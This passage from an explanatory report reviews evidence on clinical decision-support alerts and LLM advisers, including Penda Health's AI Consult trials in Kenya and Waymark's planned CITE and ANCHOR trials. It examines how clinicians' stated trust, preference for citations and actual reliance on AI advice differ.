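If hospitals did count clicks on sources, they would need to interpret low counts carefully. A pharmacist who knows the metformin label has no reason to open it again. An alert that quotes the relevant sentence might also get fewer clicks than one with only a link, because the doctor has already read what matters. A hospital would learn more by reviewing decisions to see whether clinicians who opened the source overrode the alert more appropriately. Even then, the difference might arise because those clinicians were more careful to begin with, as with the students.

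### Alerts that the software hides

Hospitals can hide irrelevant alerts. In April 2023, Sanford Health stopped showing its painkiller alerts in surgical areas because orders there last only a short time. Masud and colleagues found that in 52% of Alabama's allergy alerts, the patient had received the same drug since the hospital recorded the allergy, and in 70%, the patient had received it at some point. They suggest that the hospital could potentially suppress 52% to 70% of the alerts safely, because these patients presumably tolerate the drug.

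The presumption needs checking, because the study recorded that patients received the drug but not how they reacted. Masud and colleagues also acknowledge that their results could instead reflect clinicians overriding most interruptive alerts out of habit. In that case, an earlier dose may show only that someone dismissed an earlier alert. If software treats that dose as evidence of safety, one careless override could suppress every later warning.

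The same rule would be dangerous for metformin. If the woman has taken the drug for six years and her eGFR falls from 38 to 26, software that hides alerts about drugs a patient has taken before would hide the metformin alert, even though she must now stop taking it according to the label.

A machine-learning model could make finer distinctions, but it would need examples of alerts worth hiding. Past overrides are the easiest examples to collect, but they are a poor choice because the model would learn to hide whatever tired clinicians ignored. If trained on the Alabama overrides, it would hide almost every allergy alert. Expert reviews would be better examples, but they are expensive, and the studies above differ widely on which overrides are appropriate.

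In the 1,000-order illustration, suppose a model hides 80% of the false alerts and, by mistake, 10% of the true ones. The 108 alerts fall to about 28, of which eight are true. Checking those at one minute each takes 28 minutes, almost the same as checking all 108 at 15 seconds each. But with the model, doctors never see one of the nine true alerts and cannot tell which patient it concerned.

A doctor can question an alert that appears, even one that gives an instruction without a reason, but not one that is hidden. When no alert appears, the doctor can't tell from the screen whether the software found no problem, lacked the laboratory result or suppressed the warning as not worth showing. Doctors may also be reassured when no alert appears, as the students seem to have been when the simulator failed to flag a dangerous drug.

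Someone else therefore has to check the suppressed alerts. In the kidney-disease trial, the system recorded when the alert would have appeared for doctors in the comparison group but did not show it to them. A hospital could record suppressed alerts in the same way and have pharmacists review a random sample each month. If 1 in 100 suppressed alerts concerned a real hazard, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

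## Studies of AI advice in working clinics

Three studies have evaluated the same LLM adviser in Kenyan clinics. Physicians who read the records judged that clinicians made fewer errors and kept better notes with it, but a randomised trial found no clear effect on how patients fared over the next two weeks. The software gives reasons for its advice but doesn't seem to show sources. In the United States, the health-care organisation Waymark plans to test a checker that quotes its evidence.

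### How AI Consult works

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. In February 2024, Penda added AI Consult, an advice tool that used OpenAI's GPT-4o, to its electronic record system. Officers had to click a button to get advice.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the automatic version that replaced it in January 2025:

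1. The officer fills in the patient's main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis or the medicines, and moves to another part of the record.
2. The software sends everything recorded so far to the LLM, along with instructions, examples and a summary of relevant guidelines.
3. The LLM returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.
4. Green appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell that the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a message that the officer has to acknowledge before continuing.
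5. The officer can change the plan or leave it alone. If the officer changes it, the software checks it again.

Penda had first considered running the check when the officer sent the patient to the pharmacy or laboratory. By then, officers had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back.

In one case, an officer prescribed the antibiotic metronidazole for a 17-month-old with watery diarrhoea. A red message appeared with the explanation that the drug is not indicated in uncomplicated gastroenteritis unless a test has found a protozoal infection. The officer removed the prescription.

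That message doesn't name or link to a guideline, and neither do the other full examples that Korom and colleagues published. They resemble the metformin alert that gives an instruction with a reason. The officer could confirm from the chart that the stool test had found no parasites, but would have to look up the rule about metronidazole elsewhere.

### A review of 1,469 consultations

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined the earlier button version, which had no access to guideline text. A panel of doctors practising in Kenya read records from July to September 2024 and compared the officer's original notes, the LLM's advice and the final record for each consultation.

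| What the panel found | Consultations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The advice contained a hallucination | 50 | 3.4% |
| The advice fully or mostly matched local guidelines | 1,455 | 99% |
| The advice included a potentially harmful recommendation | 115 | 7.8% |
| The officer changed nothing in response | 917 | 62% |

Some of the hallucinations were misread abbreviations, which citing a guideline would not have corrected. For example, the model read "FGC" as female genital circumcision when the officer had meant "fair general condition". It also treated an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, although readings are normally slightly lower at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres.

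Only 14 of the 1,469 responses failed to match the guidelines, so at least 101 of the 115 harmful ones matched them fully or mostly. A response several paragraphs long can be mostly right and still contain one dangerous suggestion. It can also leave something out, and 37 of the harmful responses omitted an important possible diagnosis.

Advice can also follow the guideline for the wrong disease. One five-year-old had a runny nose and snoring for a month. The model's answer focused on treating sinusitis and did not mention enlarged adenoids, and the panel marked this as incomplete reasoning. Every sentence in such an answer could agree with a sinusitis guideline, and citing a source for each one would make the answer look more reliable without making it more suitable for the child.

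The harm ratings are uncertain. The panel rated 37 of the harmful responses as major safety concerns, but ten of those ratings came from one reviewer. Follow-up reviews found no patients injured by the advice.

### Did officers prefer the bad advice?

According to Agweyu and colleagues, officers acted at least partly on 58% of the harmful advice (67 of 115 cases) and 22% of the beneficial advice. The two percentages aren't comparable, so they don't show that officers preferred harmful advice.

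The 22% appears to be 118 of the 547 consultations in which the panel found a safety concern in the officer's original notes. In those 118, the officer changed the record and reduced the risk, fully in 67 cases and partly in 51. So an officer had to change the record to count as following good advice.

When the researchers re-examined the major safety concerns, they found that most were omissions, such as the software endorsing a wrong treatment that the officer had already chosen. An officer who then left the record unchanged could count as having followed harmful advice, so the 58% probably includes mistakes that officers would have made without the software.

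The low response to good advice is harder to dismiss. In 362 consultations, the original notes contained a safety concern, the model gave helpful guidance and the officer continued with the risky plan. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that officers had lost confidence after the model recommended tests and drugs that the clinics didn't have. A link to a guideline might have reassured some of them, but it would not have made those tests and drugs available.

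### Getting clinicians to respond

Korom and colleagues tested the automatic version from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Penda randomly gave it to half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. The software also ran for the other officers but showed them nothing, so the researchers could count the alerts those officers would have seen. The paper reports 39,849 visits in total, although its two groups add up to 39,579.

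For the main results, 108 physicians rated a random sample of visits without knowing which officers had AI Consult. The table covers March and April, after officers had spent a month getting used to the software.

| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult | 95% confidence interval | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% | 22% to 41% | 11 |
| Tests | 10% | 1% to 19% | 28 |
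| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% | 14 |

These figures imply that, by the raters' standards, diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29% with AI Consult, and treatment errors fell from about 57% to 49%.

In the first month, the reduction for tests was slightly larger (14%), but those for diagnosis (6%) and treatment (4%) were smaller and could each have been due to chance. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved, which it called the "left in red" rate. At the start, this was 35% to 40% in both groups, so the officers who could see the alerts were resolving few more problems than those who couldn't.

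Penda responded with a campaign in which respected colleagues in each clinic coached the others, and managers discussed real cases where a red alert had improved care. Penda told each officer their own left-in-red rate and how they ranked against other officers, and praised those who did well. It also taught officers to write their notes during the visit, because some wrote them after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. The left-in-red rate fell to 20% among officers with AI Consult and stayed at about 40% among the others.

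So officers can learn to act on AI advice much more often even if it shows no source. The campaign may not explain all of the increase, because Penda also made the software faster and officers had more practice with it. But many of the obstacles were practical, and a citation would not have removed them.

The left-in-red target counts every red alert as correct, so an officer who rightly rejects a bad one gets a worse score. One officer complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. Pressure to clear such alerts could increase automation bias.

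Raters found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red treatment alert and in 34% of those that ended with a green tick. The colours were therefore informative, but an officer who took green as approval would have missed many errors.

### How far to trust the error reductions

The physicians rated written records, and AI Consult prompted officers to write more. By the end, the median note was about 600 characters long for officers with AI Consult and 490 for the others. Some of the improvement, especially in history-taking, may therefore be better documentation of the same care. Better documentation does not as easily explain the drop in wrong prescriptions.

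When two raters judged the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only modestly better than chance (kappa of 0.22 to 0.29). Random disagreement like this would usually make a real difference look smaller, not create one. OpenAI funded the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis, so an independent trial was important.

Patients did not report a clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those seen with AI Consult were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those seen without it. The difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 38% of patients answered the follow-up call. The extra checking also took time. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 minutes without it.

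### The randomised trial of 9,691 patients

A mostly different team then ran a trial with patient outcomes as its main measure. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in *Nature Medicine* on 26 June 2026. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Three of the authors work at Penda, but a panel of six outside family physicians judged the outcomes.

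The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the automatic version. It enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and analysed 9,347 of them. Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

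The AI group had a higher failure rate than the control group in the raw results but a lower one after adjustment, probably because the groups had different mixes of clinics. For example, the Zimmerman clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while Pipeline contributed 90 and 585. If the clinics with more AI patients also had higher failure rates, the raw comparison would make AI Consult look worse than it was. The adjusted estimate is about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more, which rules out a large benefit but not a small one.

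The physicians also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. The odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high in the AI group for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note. *AI decision support sharpens primary care notes, treatment plans* (2026), epocrates' summary for doctors, describes this as "about 70% more likely", which confuses odds with probability. For instance, if 60% of the control group's plans were appropriate, odds 1.7 times as high would mean about 72% were appropriate in the AI group.

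Specific treatment decisions did not clearly improve. Among patients with a fever of at least 38°C, Agweyu and colleagues found correct antibiotic use in 61 of 145 (42%) in the AI group and 79 of 170 (46%) in the control group. Diagnosis of high blood pressure or malnutrition did not clearly differ between the groups either. Antibiotic spending was about 15 US cents lower per patient with AI Consult, which suggests that some prescriptions changed, but the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance.

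The reviewers also examined 1,000 red alerts. They considered 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The reviewers thought the officer's choice was unjustified in 716 cases. Officers followed the advice fully or not at all in only 427 cases, so at least 289 of the choices judged unjustified must have involved partial compliance. Since most of the advice was good, the main problem seems to have been that officers followed too little of it.

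The trial added no incentives or enforcement to encourage use. It also began four days after the earlier rollout ended, so some officers in the control group may already have used AI Consult and learned from it. During that rollout, the share of visits in which the software's first check came back red fell from 45% to 35% among officers who had it, which suggests they were avoiding some mistakes before the software warned them. If officers in the control group kept such improvements, the difference between the trial's groups would be smaller.

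### Why better care may not show up in outcomes

Most of these patients would have recovered anyway. About 60% had a fever or an infection, and 98% of the control group avoided treatment failure. The child with watery diarrhoea was better off without metronidazole, but would probably have got well within 14 days even with it. Other benefits take longer to appear. In one of Korom and colleagues' cases, a red alert led an officer to add iron-deficiency anaemia, which takes months to treat, to a toddler's diagnosis.

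A rough calculation shows how small the effect might be. Suppose that 20 in every 1,000 patients have a treatment failure, that errors in treatment cause half of those failures, and that AI Consult prevents 13% of the errors. Then

failures avoided per 1,000 patients = 20 × 0.5 × 0.13 = 1.3

The "half" is an invented figure, but the resulting fall of 1.3 failures per 1,000 is far smaller than the trial could detect. Its sample size was chosen to detect a fall from 20 per 1,000 to 10. Detecting a fall of 1.3 would have required roughly 175,000 patients in each group.

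Patients' reactions can also hide an improvement in prescribing. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who received an inappropriate medicine sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Patients may be more satisfied when they leave with an antibiotic they don't need. If so, more of them could return to a clinic with unresolved symptoms when prescribing improves, and the trial would have counted those visits as treatment failure.

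Still, the trial can't establish that the improved notes and plans helped patients. A plan can be better written without changing what the patient takes at home, and that may have happened here, since antibiotic decisions didn't clearly improve.

### Waymark's trials of a checker that quotes its evidence

Waymark, which provides care to people on Medicaid (US public insurance for people with low incomes), has completed a trial of a checker that applied a general set of fixed rules. UCSF's *A Randomized Controlled Trial of CITE*, the registry entry for a newer trial, describes the earlier trial only briefly. It reports that the checker raised roughly 30 or more uninformative flags per encounter and that the trial had null results.

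At 30 seconds each, 30 flags would take 15 minutes to read. Hospital clinicians override most alerts even when they get far fewer, so few clinicians may well have read them all. But the entry doesn't include the trial's data, so we can't tell whether the number of flags caused the null result.

CITE (Clinical Inference Tethered to Evidence) is meant to raise fewer flags by checking the individual patient's details. After an AI system has written a care plan, CITE compares the plan with a fixed library of full-text evidence. It looks for five kinds of hazard:

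- a drug that the patient's diagnosis or laboratory result rules out
- a drug to which the patient is allergic
- a high-risk medicine that the plan has dropped
- a treatment that guidelines recommend for the patient but the plan omits
- a number that the evidence contradicts.

Each flag comes with a word-for-word quote and a citation. For example, if a plan continued metformin for the man with an eGFR of 22, CITE should flag it and could quote the label's rule against using the drug when eGFR is below 30.

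Waymark plans to randomise 240 patients equally among three groups: care without AI, an AI-written plan with ordinary safety guardrails, or the same kind of plan with guardrails and CITE. The trial has two main outcomes. One is how accurately CITE flags hazards, judged against the assessments of clinicians who don't know which group a patient was in. The other is how many flags clinicians receive and how often they accept them, compared between the two AI groups.

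The number of hazards left in each group is a secondary outcome because such hazards are uncommon. With 80 patients per group, a hazard rate of 5% would produce four cases in the guardrail group. If CITE halved the rate, its group would have two, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Detecting such a reduction reliably would take about 900 patients per group.

According to the registry entry, the main outcomes avoid this problem because they don't depend on comparing rare events between groups. This is true of the number of flags, and of specificity, since most plans will be safe. The argument is less convincing for sensitivity, because the precision of that estimate depends on the number of real hazards. If CITE caught three out of four hazards, its measured sensitivity would be 75%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 19% to 99%.

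In August 2026, UCSF still listed the trial as not yet accepting patients.

Waymark's *ANCHOR Validation Trial in High-Risk Multidisciplinary Care* has a similar three-group design, with 240 high-risk patients in Ohio, Washington and Virginia. Doctors in the first group write their own plans, those in the second use Gemini 3.1 Pro with a safety prompt and retrieval, and those in the third use the same system with a checker called ANCHOR. The checker combines a library of 3,206 rules with six specialised AI agents and cites published papers.

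ANCHOR's main outcome is whether the doctor's final decision contains a serious failure, such as a contraindicated drug or a missed dangerous diagnosis. This is a better measure of clinical benefit than the accuracy of the flags, but Waymark acknowledges that the trial is too small to determine whether ANCHOR works. The trial was recruiting in June 2026. The CITE entry doesn't name the earlier rule-based trial, so it is unclear whether that trial was ANCHOR.

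### Which study isolates the effect of a source?

None of them does, because no study gives clinicians the same advice with and without its source.

| Study | What it compares | Source shown with the advice | What it can't separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of 1,469 consultations | Notes before and after advice | None described | No group without AI, and no sourced version |
| Comparison of 39,849 visits | AI Consult with no AI advice | None in the published examples | Whether a source would have changed officers' responses |
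| Trial of 9,691 patients | AI Consult with no AI advice | None described | Whether a source would have changed officers' responses |
| Waymark's rule-based trial | Not described in the CITE entry | Not described | Not enough detail to judge |
| CITE | No AI, AI plan, and AI plan with CITE | Quote and citation | The quote from the flag it comes with |
| ANCHOR | No AI, AI plan, and AI plan with ANCHOR | References to papers | The references from the rules and agents |

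If clinicians in the CITE group accept many flags, the quotes may have persuaded them, or the flags may have been right. Waymark could test this by adding a fourth group that receives CITE's flags without the quotes, but 80 patients per group might produce too few flags to show much.

Penda is better placed to run this experiment. During the 2025 rollout, about 40% of the 20,589 visits with AI Consult, or roughly 8,000, began with a red alert for at least one part of the record. Penda could add the relevant guideline passage to a random half of such alerts and compare how officers respond to good and bad advice. If 4% of the alerts were unsafe or inappropriate, as in the trial, about 170 bad alerts would have a passage and 170 would not. By the earlier calculation, that is close to the number needed to detect a fall from 65% to 50% in how often clinicians resist wrong advice. Finding the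 bad alerts would be the expensive part, since physicians would have to review thousands of alerts.

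## What clinicians say they trust

In surveys and interviews, clinicians say they want to know what AI advice is based on, and most prefer an alert that links to the research. They also say they trust AI less when the patient is sicker. But what clinicians say poorly predicts what they do with the advice. In one study, intensive care clinicians rated an AI system as more useful when it explained its recommendations than when it gave the recommendations alone, but they agreed with it no more often.

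### Trust falls as patients get sicker

Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare, a hospital group in Atlanta, and interviewed 11. About two thirds of those surveyed worked in intensive care and most of the rest in emergency departments.

For a stable patient on an ordinary ward, 75% said they would trust AI recommendations somewhat or strongly. That fell to 47% for a ward patient who was getting worse, and to 44% for both a critically ill patient in intensive care and an undiagnosed emergency patient. At least 18 of the 57 therefore said they would trust AI with the stable patient but not with the critically ill one.

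Darla and colleagues think this is because clinicians believe that high-stakes decisions need more human judgment. They suggest that hospitals introduce AI for lower-risk patients first and extend it as trust grows, although they didn't test this. This cautious approach could mean that hospitals first use AI where clinicians need the least help.

Five of the interviewees also discussed a man with septic shock, a life-threatening drop in blood pressure caused by infection. They were sceptical of AI advice about his first fluids and antibiotics, which follow a standard protocol, but more open to it for later choices, such as which drug to use to raise his blood pressure. Five people are too few to be sure, but clinicians may trust AI advice less when the illness is more severe and more when the decision is harder.

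In the survey, 79% agreed that overreliance on AI poses risks to patients. The same share said they trust AI more when they understand how it produces its output, and everyone rated transparency as important. But students in the prescribing simulator skipped checks despite a warning, so knowing about the risk doesn't necessarily prevent overreliance.

The respondents were volunteers, and the researchers could not calculate a response rate. The survey also dates from early 2025, when only 39% of the respondents had used AI in clinical practice. The American Medical Association has since reported a much higher figure for US physicians in *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*, so opinions at Emory may have changed.

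### Three pairs of mock alerts

The 11 interviewees compared three pairs of invented alerts. Every alert advised switching a patient's intravenous fluid from normal saline to a balanced crystalloid, a salt solution closer in composition to blood plasma. The alerts' design came from a trial in which an algorithm identifies infected patients who may be more likely to survive with the balanced crystalloid.

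| Pair | First version | Second version | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Buttons to accept or reject the change | The software changes the order unless the clinician cancels | 10 of 11 chose the first |
| Evidence | Brief message with no citation | Rationale and a link to the research | 7 of 11 chose the second |
| Mention of AI | Says that an AI algorithm made the recommendation | Gives clinical reasons and doesn't mention AI | 8 of 11 chose the second |

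The evidence pair is the most relevant. An emergency physician said that links to the rationale were "always going to be helpful" and that advice without robust data behind it would not earn trust. The argument for a shorter alert was that it saves time. Two participants wanted a brief message that still had a link. One nurse asked for a short version with studies to open "when I actually have time", and another warned that people avoid tools that require more clicks. The other two participants presumably preferred the bare alert, but the article's main text doesn't give their reasons.

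So nine of the 11 wanted a link in some form, and they disagreed mainly about how much text should come with it. The seven who chose the longer alert may have been attracted by its explanation of the recommendation rather than by the link. The versions in each of the three pairs differed in several ways, and every participant saw the pairs in the same order, so an opinion formed on one pair could have affected the next.

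The sample was also tiny, with only 11 people. Even if clinicians in general were evenly split between the two versions, seven or more people in a group that size would prefer the longer one about 27% of the time. Six of the 11 were nurses, although the alert is about changing a fluid order, which is usually a prescriber's decision. Several of the researchers also work on the trial that the alert came from.

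The preference for leaving any mention of AI out of alerts is awkward, since all the participants had stressed that AI should be explainable. One intensive care physician said people were "getting burnt out by the term". But an alert that hides the algorithm leaves out part of the basis for its recommendation. A linked study of the two fluids can explain why one might be better, but not why the software selected this patient.

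### Taking part of the advice

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues recorded clinicians' treatment decisions as well as their opinions of the software. They asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while working through real patients' cases on a screen. All the patients had sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection.

The advice came from the AI Clinician, a model that learned from past patients' records which treatments were associated with lower mortality. It recommended an amount of intravenous fluid and a dose of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The software could not cite a guideline passage for these recommendations because no passage stated them.

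Each clinician made one decision without AI and three with an AI recommendation. One recommendation came alone, one came with a chart of the measurements that had influenced the model, and one came with a chart comparing how similar patients had done under different treatments.

Clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful, and said it increased their confidence more, when they saw the chart of measurements than when they saw only the recommendation. But they chose the same treatment as the AI about 42% of the time with either version, compared with 33% when they hadn't seen its advice. With 24 decisions per version, the gap is about two decisions, so the study is too small to rule out a modest effect of either the advice or the explanations.

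The transcripts explain some of this. Half of the clinicians neither accepted nor rejected the advice as a whole, an approach Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiation.

| Response | Clinicians | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Kept to their own plan in every case |
| Negotiate | 12 | Often took one part of the advice, such as the fluid, the dose or the timing |
| Consider | 3 | Followed all of it when unsure and none of it otherwise |
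| Trust | 2 | Accepted at least part of it in every case |

One clinician, for instance, agreed that a patient might need a vasopressor but wanted to give fluids first and wait a couple of hours. A doctor could also accept the metformin alert in part, perhaps by lowering the woman's dose and repeating the kidney test instead of stopping the drug. An alert log would probably record that as an override. In the randomised trial, the Kenyan officers followed more than half of the red alerts only in part, so partial acceptance seems common in real clinics too.

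It is unknown whether negotiation helps patients. The researchers chose sepsis because the best treatment is often unclear, so they had no correct answers to compare the clinicians' decisions against. A clinician who gives the recommended fluid but not the vasopressor may have improved on the advice, or may have separated two treatments that work best together.

### When clinicians want a guideline and when they want something new

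Eight of the 24 clinicians said they expected the AI's recommendations to follow the sepsis guidelines. A later study by some of the same researchers, *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues, 2026), suggests that this expectation depends on the decision being made. The researchers followed six intensive care teams on their morning rounds and then gave 25 physicians in specialist training four complex sepsis cases.

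For decisions that a guideline already covers, such as starting antibiotics for suspected sepsis, clinicians wanted the software to confirm their plan and saw little use for new information. One said the software gave "an extra level of confidence when everything matches".

Guidelines don't cover some decisions, such as how much more fluid to give or which drug to withdraw first as a patient recovers, and physicians make these decisions differently. For these, clinicians asked for what one participant called "true data", meaning results from studies they could identify or from patients similar to theirs. One physician valued the software's summary of past practice because no study had addressed the question.

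For the man with an eGFR of 22, a quotation from the metformin label gives his doctor all the confirmation needed. But when the woman with an eGFR of 38 renews her prescription, the quotation only confirms that her doctor must choose whether to stop or continue the drug. Figures on how similar patients did after each choice would be more useful, and a guideline citation can't supply them.

Advice can also influence clinicians when it comes with little evidence. In one of the four cases, all the AI displays mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid. Of the 19 physicians who saw a display, 12 considered giving a diuretic, and nine of those 12 gave one. Of the six physicians who had no AI, one considered it. The displays said different things about the treatment, so the mention alone may have prompted physicians to consider it.

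### What clinicians say about checking

Clinicians say they often check AI output. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Medical Training*, 67% of the medical students and residents who used generative AI said they compared its output with textbooks or other validated sources most of the time or always. German trainees in general practice described this method most often in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, and some also checked the sources the LLM gave. One said noticing a mistake takes "a certain amount of knowledge." Primary care doctors interviewed for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* also relied on gut feeling or asked the model further questions.

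Looking in a separate reference takes longer than opening the AI's own citation, but it is a stronger check because it can turn up something the answer left out.

The most direct evidence on whether doctors open citations comes from journalism. NBC News asked doctors how often they clicked on the sources in OpenEvidence, the medical question-answering product. Most said they did so only after an unexpected result, according to Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says*. NBC spoke to just over two dozen people, including administrators and students, according to beSpacific's *Most U.S. doctors are quietly using this AI tool*, so this was not a survey. Mint's *OpenEvidence becomes go-to AI assistant for nearly 65% of US doctors* quotes an emergency physician who usually clicks through to the papers.

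Checking only surprising answers is efficient, but it misses errors that the clinician shares with the system. In the CORA experiment, the system was wrong in 92 decisions. The physician had first chosen the right answer in 48 of these, so the disagreement would have prompted a check. In the other 44, the physician was also wrong, and the system's answer would not have seemed surprising when both had picked the same wrong option.

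People may also overstate how much they check. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* surveyed 56 health professionals who regularly used generative AI, mostly for letters and discharge summaries. They said they verified 70% of its output line by line, but nobody observed them doing it. Those who trusted it more verified less. Logged behaviour can be quite different, although the example here involves another task. In *When patrons “click” with the library’s literature searches*, people opened only 10% of the links to scholarly articles that a library had sent them.

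Clinicians who open a source still have to assess it. In *Assessing How Healthcare Providers Find Information Regarding the Benefits and Harms*, a survey of 124 providers that wasn't about AI, only a third reported using traditional critical appraisal, and many judged a source by its reputation. *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* found that physicians' satisfaction with answers to difficult medical questions did not correlate with the objective quality of the citations. So a hospital that chose software based on which answers its doctors liked could end up with poor citations.

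### Trust, preference and reliance

*Do I Trust the AI?* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as a willingness to rely on others under uncertainty. A doctor can have that willingness and never act on it. She might say in a survey that she trusts kidney alerts, choose the version with a link when a researcher shows her two, and then renew metformin that afternoon without reading the alert. All three observations would be accurate, but the survey answer shows her attitude and the choice shows which design she prefers, so only the renewal is evidence about reliance.

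Researchers do not always keep these measurements separate. Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, had three physicians rank three AI systems' answers to 315 exam-style cases. The physicians most often gave first place to the system that could search the literature and show its steps. The paper calls this ranking "behavioral trust", but the physicians treated no patients and only stated which answer they would be willing to adopt.

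One criterion for a high rank was willingness to adopt the answer without extensively cross-referencing the literature. A system could therefore rank well partly because physicians felt less need to check it. The paper also counts every wrong answer that a physician ranked first as overreliance, but one answer had to come first in each case. If all three systems were wrong, the physician would count as over-relying on one of them regardless of how they were ranked.

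Clinicians' preferences can conflict with good results. Emory's clinicians overwhelmingly wanted to approve a change themselves, but Darla and colleagues acknowledge that busy staff may miss or postpone optional alerts. Higher trust ratings, such as those in the large trial of atomic fact-checking, don't guarantee better decisions.

### What an experiment would not record

Interviews are better than experiments at finding out why clinicians reject advice. In the 2023 sepsis study, the AI sometimes recommended 75 millilitres of fluid over four hours because the model grouped doses into ranges that didn't match normal practice. One clinician compared that dose to "sprinkling water on her". An experiment would have recorded only the rejection, and its designers might have wrongly concluded that the software needed better evidence.

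Eleven of the 24 clinicians in that study said they would want more information from the bedside that the AI had no access to, such as an ultrasound scan or a test of how the patient's blood pressure responds to raising the legs. An emergency physician at Emory complained about "a lot of garbage" in recorded vital signs. A link to a guideline would not address either concern, because both are about the patient's data.

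Workload also matters, and a quiet simulation with one case at a time can easily hide its effect. The Emory respondents rated fitting into their work without disruption as the most important factor in making AI support succeed, ahead of clear recommendations and training. Among the 22 who had already used AI, 12 named insufficient training as a barrier and 12 named lack of trust. Some interviewees remembered that earlier software was introduced with hardly any explanation, so part of their distrust may have begun before they saw any AI advice.

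Advice that matches a protocol can be unsuitable where local practice differs. A clinician in a neurological intensive care unit told Sivaraman and colleagues that protecting the brain sometimes takes priority over the blood pressure target in the sepsis protocol. Software that quoted the protocol accurately would therefore give the wrong target for some of that unit's patients. If an experiment scored answers against the protocol, the clinician's resistance to that advice would count as an error.

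Liability is harder to study in either of these ways. Nobody can sue a participant over an invented patient, so experiments leave out a pressure that could lead doctors to follow an alert or document why they didn't. Darla and colleagues mention concern about accountability, fatigue with the term "AI" and distrust as possible reasons why participants disliked alerts that named AI. A doctor worried about a lawsuit might also want a citation as a record that the decision had support, whether or not she reads it.
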